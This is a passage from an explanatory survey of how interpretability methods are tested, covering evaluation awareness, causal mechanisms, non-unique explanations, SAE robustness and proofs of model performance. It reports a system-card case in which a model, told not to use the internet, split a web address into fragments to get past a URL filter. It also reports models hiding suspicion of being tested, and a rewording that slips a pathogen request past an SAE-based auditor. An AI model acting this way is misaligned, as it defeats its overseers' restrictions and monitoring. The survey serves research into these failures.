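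The percentages themselves mean little. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 descriptions would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Checking more tokens would raise that chance. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparing conditions.

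Researchers have to intervene on such a representation to test whether it affects behaviour. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, and its card for the model covers both measuring unspoken awareness of tests and suppressing it inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, reports signs of private suspicion in about 29% of transcripts. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a commentary on the card, reports that the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and was somewhat more deceptive when the researchers suppressed these representations. This is the right kind of evidence for the causal claim, although steering can also work through pathways that are normally dormant.

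Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) relies more heavily on NLAs. In one case, Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet, and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. It then split the web address into fragments that the filter wouldn't recognise. The NLA described the fragments as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". But a reader who saw the blocked request and the fragments would probably have reached the same conclusion, so it's hard to say what the NLA added.

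Anthropic warns in the card that NLAs can invent things, and that a description alone shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is acting on that concept. The blog post accompanying *Would this change your answer?* says that most case studies in system cards don't show what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, and advises treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. It adds that a statement about what a model believed often implies a causal claim. For example, a report that a model saw its way around a restriction as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have obeyed the restriction had it thought the workaround illegitimate.

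Another approach is to build a model whose unspoken awareness is known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this, then asks an activation oracle whether the model believes it is in a test or in real use, giving the two options in both orders to cancel any bias towards the last one. The oracle's answer can then be checked, but it is again unclear whether planted awareness resembles the natural kind.

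### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

Knowledge of a model's mechanisms has also helped predict whether its answer is right, which running the model can't settle. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly on Llama 3 8B in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They propose that if a model solves a task in a consistent way, its answer to an unfamiliar input is more trustworthy when it uses its usual mechanism.

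In the task about Mary and John, the researchers use distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the position of the repeated name, working with sentences that it completes correctly. To check a new sentence, they copy the stored position from it into k of these familiar sentences, one at a time. The score is

(number of patched runs that give the name the mechanism predicts) / k

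If the model has computed the position properly, nearly all the patched runs should give the predicted name. If it hasn't, many won't, which suggests its answer to the new sentence is unreliable too.

The researchers compared this with two standard methods. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and the other trains a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to recognise mistakes. Each cell gives the AUROC of the best version of each method for telling right answers from wrong ones, first on familiar inputs and then on altered ones.

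| Task, and what changed | Model's confidence | Probe | Causal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? (new currency format) | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Mary and John (names in another language) | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Recalling facts (different examples in the prompt) | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
| Exam questions (distracting text added) | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |

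On the price task, the probe was the best of the three until the currency format changed, and then it was little better than guessing. It had presumably relied on patterns that happened to accompany mistakes in the familiar prompts. The causal method's performance fell much less. It was the best method in 8 of 10 altered settings, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

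This success depends on conditions that CHIVE's tools lacked. Huang, Tao and colleagues could intervene on activations, and they chose tasks whose mechanism earlier research had at least partly worked out. On exam questions, which share little beyond their multiple-choice format, the method was a slightly worse predictor of correctness than the model's confidence on familiar inputs and only a slightly better one on altered inputs. It predicts only whether an answer is right, not what a wrong answer will be, and it requires k extra runs of the model for every input.

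Locations with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted the model's mistakes better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some locations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes what they hold just as easily when it goes on to give a wrong answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues suggest choosing the better predictor of mistakes when two locations have a similar IIA.

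## What the tests can establish in theory

Researchers can use a model's usual mechanism to predict its errors only if they have found that mechanism. A perfect test score doesn't guarantee that they have, because a different explanation might score just as well.

### Many explanations for one network

A network could compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1, by first computing two neurons, p = 2A + B and q = A + 2B. Later layers would then compute XOR from p and q.

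| A | B | p | q | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A researcher who describes this as a series of logic gates has to decide at what value each neuron counts as on. If p is on from 1 and q only from 3, then p means "A or B", q means "A and B", and the answer is "p and not q". If the thresholds are swapped, so are the meanings. If both neurons are on from 2, p copies A, q copies B, and the later layers compute the answer from those copies. Each reading fits the table perfectly, but p represents something different in each. Patching might rule some of them out, because it can create combinations that no input produces, such as p = 0 with q = 2.

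Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such explanations in an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates per circuit. They then took two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map their variables onto neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Both algorithms had such mappings, so even perfect results from patching did not single out one explanation.

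Increasing the network's size from two to five neurons per layer raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the denser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can count all the valid circuits in a language model, so it is unclear how severe the problem is there.

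These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out. A network with two redundant routes to the answer would have a perfect circuit for each, and both would be real. Cases where different algorithms fit the same network are harder to dismiss.

One response is to set stricter criteria for explanations. The completeness test used on the indirect-object circuit, for example, would reject a circuit that leaves out a redundant route. Preferring the simplest explanation helps less, since in these experiments it still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues also question why one extra node should rule out an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to give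 a causal reason for anything it leaves out. They leave open whether any realistic set of criteria would always pick out one explanation.

The other reply is to accept several explanations if each predicts well. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics are built on different quantities but make identical predictions. Williams and colleagues also accept several explanations, but the explanations in their biology examples are at different levels, whereas the XOR explanations are rivals at the same level and for the same purpose.

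Accepting several explanations is reasonable as long as they agree on everything people will use them for. Two explanations that place a variable in different neurons imply different edits to the network, and they may also predict different behaviour on an untested input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that non-uniqueness helps explain the field's false discoveries and unstable results.

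### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Distributed alignment search uses straight directions in a layer's state, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. A researcher could use any reversible function to rewrite the state in new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between two runs, and convert the result back.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this function can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

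- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as pieces of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the function can work as a lookup table. Each state identifies its input, so the function can add a label with whatever value the algorithm would have computed for that input. Swapping labels between runs often creates a combination that no input produces, and the function can map that combination to any state. If the algorithm's answer after a swap should be 2001, the function maps the combination to a state from which the network outputs 2001. The function is then computing the algorithm's answer itself, so the perfect score gives no information about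 how the network does the task.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Untrained transformers almost certainly satisfy the second, apart from rounding errors. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

The proof shows only that a suitable function exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the sentences about Mary and John. The smaller models never learn the task. Small reversible networks used as the function still reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, so the algorithm "aligned" with models that couldn't do the task.

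Restricting the function to linear maps, as ordinary alignment search does, made the results more informative. On the 410-million-parameter model, the linear score rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while a sufficiently flexible function scored nearly 100% throughout. In a smaller network that compares pairs of items, the relevant variables were much harder to find with linear maps in the third layer than in earlier ones. With flexible functions, this difference disappeared. The restriction is only a partial safeguard, because the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

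Flexible functions did badly on test sentences with names that were absent from training. Testing on new names, or comparing with an untrained model, would therefore have exposed the problem with these alignments. But the linear direction for the name's position in GPT-2 small worked on new names.

Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to believe the model stores the feature linearly. Otherwise researchers have to trade accuracy against the complexity of the map, with no agreed way to do so. Researchers who work with probes debated the same trade-off for years without settling it.

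### Inputs that nobody sampled

An explanation can also be right on average and wrong on rare inputs. If it correctly predicts the model's behaviour on all 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level. That would be about 300 errors in a million uses, and an adversary could search for the inputs that cause them.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) looked for such inputs by paraphrasing. In one example, a safety auditor reads the SAE features that a request activates. A request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for the biological sense of "culture", and the auditor blocks it. When the request is slightly reworded, the strongest features are about workplace culture, and the auditor would let it through.

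They compared the 20 strongest features before and after each paraphrase, and measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the overlap was 0.27 in GPT-2's worst layer, which means that 8 or 9 of the 20 features remained. When a language model rewrote the sentence, the overlap was 0.05, or about two features. SAEs for four other models had higher overlaps on single synonyms, between 0.37 and 0.62.

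Some of this change in the SAE's features may accurately reflect a change in the model's behaviour, since GPT-2's most likely next word changed for 21% of the single-word paraphrases. An SAE that kept the same features in those cases might miss a real difference.

A search of this kind can find a bad input but can't show that there are no worse ones. So for each sentence, Ladner and Althoff also construct a region of activation space that covers the altered versions, and prove a limit on how far the SAE's output can differ from the real activations anywhere in that region. In GPT-2, this limit was much higher in later layers. Searches also found larger errors there, so the increase wasn't only due to the proof overestimating the error.

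Fine-tuning an SAE to reduce the limit lowered it by about 90% at layer 6, but the proof could still guarantee only two or three of the original top 20 features. The method also works on only one layer at a time, because current verification tools can't follow a set of inputs through a whole language model.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

For very small models, an explanation can help prove a minimum accuracy across all possible inputs. Running a model on every input proves its accuracy, but someone who understands the model should be able to prove a similar result with less work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They judge an explanation by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy and by the length of the proof, measured in arithmetic operations.

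One study used 151 one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The explanation is that the single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. If the largest number is 50 and the others are all 49, the 50 gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. If the others are all 48, the 50 gets about 80%.

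| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Use the model's basic structure | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second proof uses the fact that if one of these models is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. This makes the proof about 4 million times shorter. The third also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of a number, so it can check many small numbers together by considering only the worst case. This makes it another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker.

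The proof must assume that whatever the explanation doesn't cover is as harmful as possible. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablating the unexplained parts with the worst possible values instead of average ones. An explanation that ignores something important therefore gives a weak guarantee. Among proofs of similar length, those that treated attention as a single simple pattern gave better guarantees for models in which that pattern was more dominant. The clearest of these trends explained about 41% of the variation.

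Even a good guarantee covers only average accuracy. At 95.3%, the proof can't rule out errors on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. Its advantage over sampling is that the result doesn't depend on which inputs the researcher happened to draw.

Proofs can also help choose between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tested two accounts of how small networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Across 100 networks, proofs based on one account never gave a useful guarantee of accuracy. Proofs based on the other guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the rest, many of which did not in fact work as the account described. However, a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the proof technique may be at fault.

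### Why the proofs don't scale

Suppose the explained parts of a model favour the right answer by 5 points, and two unexplained parts can each add or subtract up to 3. If those two parts always cancel out, the real margin is 5 on every input. But a proof that bounds them separately has to allow for a loss of 6. The guaranteed margin is −1, so the proof can't certify any answer.

In a deep network, such allowances also multiply from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) expresses the limit on the error after each layer as

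new limit = K × previous limit + error added by this layer

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each of ten layers adds an error of 0.1, the final limit is about 102. The real error may be tiny, but showing this requires knowing why the errors don't build up. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short explanation of that.

Writing a new proof by hand for every model and task was another obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* removes it in principle with a general recipe based on crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but use one set of features for many layers. The resulting guarantees are useful for a single MLP layer, but not yet for a whole model.

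Part of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. Penalising this during training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations. The change makes proofs easier, but the errors are still too large.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with well-founded estimates. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, is pursuing this idea. According to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the center plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

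The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how an explanation could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so observing one case would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million samples in all.

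The centre's goal is a method that uses an explanation to estimate a model's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in about the same computing time. Averaging 1/ε² samples gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the model's output, so the method's error must be no larger than that. An explanation could pass trivially by stating the average output, so the requirement covers many randomly chosen questions about the model, and a short explanation can't contain the answers to all of them in advance.

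Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this in a simple setting in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts with the known distribution of inputs and approximates, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and finer details of their distribution, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was greater for rarer events. But the networks were untrained and the inputs were random, and estimating the behaviour of a trained language model is much harder.

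### Prediction, understanding or use

The Alignment Research Center accepts that an explanation of this kind may be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to follow. The explanation only needs to let an algorithm make good estimates. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, suggests that matching sampling could even serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The best argument for this view is that people can check a prediction without agreeing on what understanding is. Even an explanation that nobody can read could help predict a disaster too rare to appear in any test.

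Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider prediction and control necessary for understanding but not sufficient. A curve fitted to past training runs may predict the next one without showing what causes the result. They contrast this with Charles Darwin's reasoning in 1862 about an orchid whose nectar lay at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. Darwin inferred that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach it, and naturalists found the moth over four decades later. A theory of why flowers have their shapes had predicted an animal nobody had seen, which a curve fitted to known moths could not have done.

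This is a good reason to value explanations that apply beyond the data they were based on. It is less clearly a reason to demand something other than prediction, because Darwin's theory is impressive for correctly predicting an unfamiliar case. Biderman and colleagues also object that most interpretability research describes a finished model without examining why training produced it. An explanation could predict that model's behaviour perfectly and still not answer this question.

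A third view is that researchers should judge their work by its practical use, because a practical task can expose an explanation that is elegant but useless. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends using measurable tasks that stand in for real safety problems, and trying simple methods such as prompting before inventing complex ones. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

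Usefulness can be a poor guide to whether an explanation is accurate or research is worth doing. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of misleading highlights shows that people can make better decisions with explanations that misreport what the model did. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is almost impossible to foresee how the most important discoveries will be used, and asks how Newton could have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it. The team's advice leaves some room for such work by allowing curiosity-driven exploration with a time limit and a practical task at the end as a check.

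Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability should help evaluate models, but that its claims must first be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A targeted test should be able to prove a claim wrong, repeated studies should find the same mechanism, and researchers should be able to use the claim to predict what will happen under stated conditions. They rate four families of methods and find that none clearly meets all three standards. SAEs, for example, fail on reproducibility. They based these ratings on their own judgement, not a formal scoring procedure.

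Their main example is a neuron that makes a translation model choose the Spanish masculine article "el". Suppose that in the available data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it might respond to men, which would be harmless. Both explanations predict every case in the data, so testing more sentences of the same kind would never distinguish them, but testing a sentence about a female doctor would.
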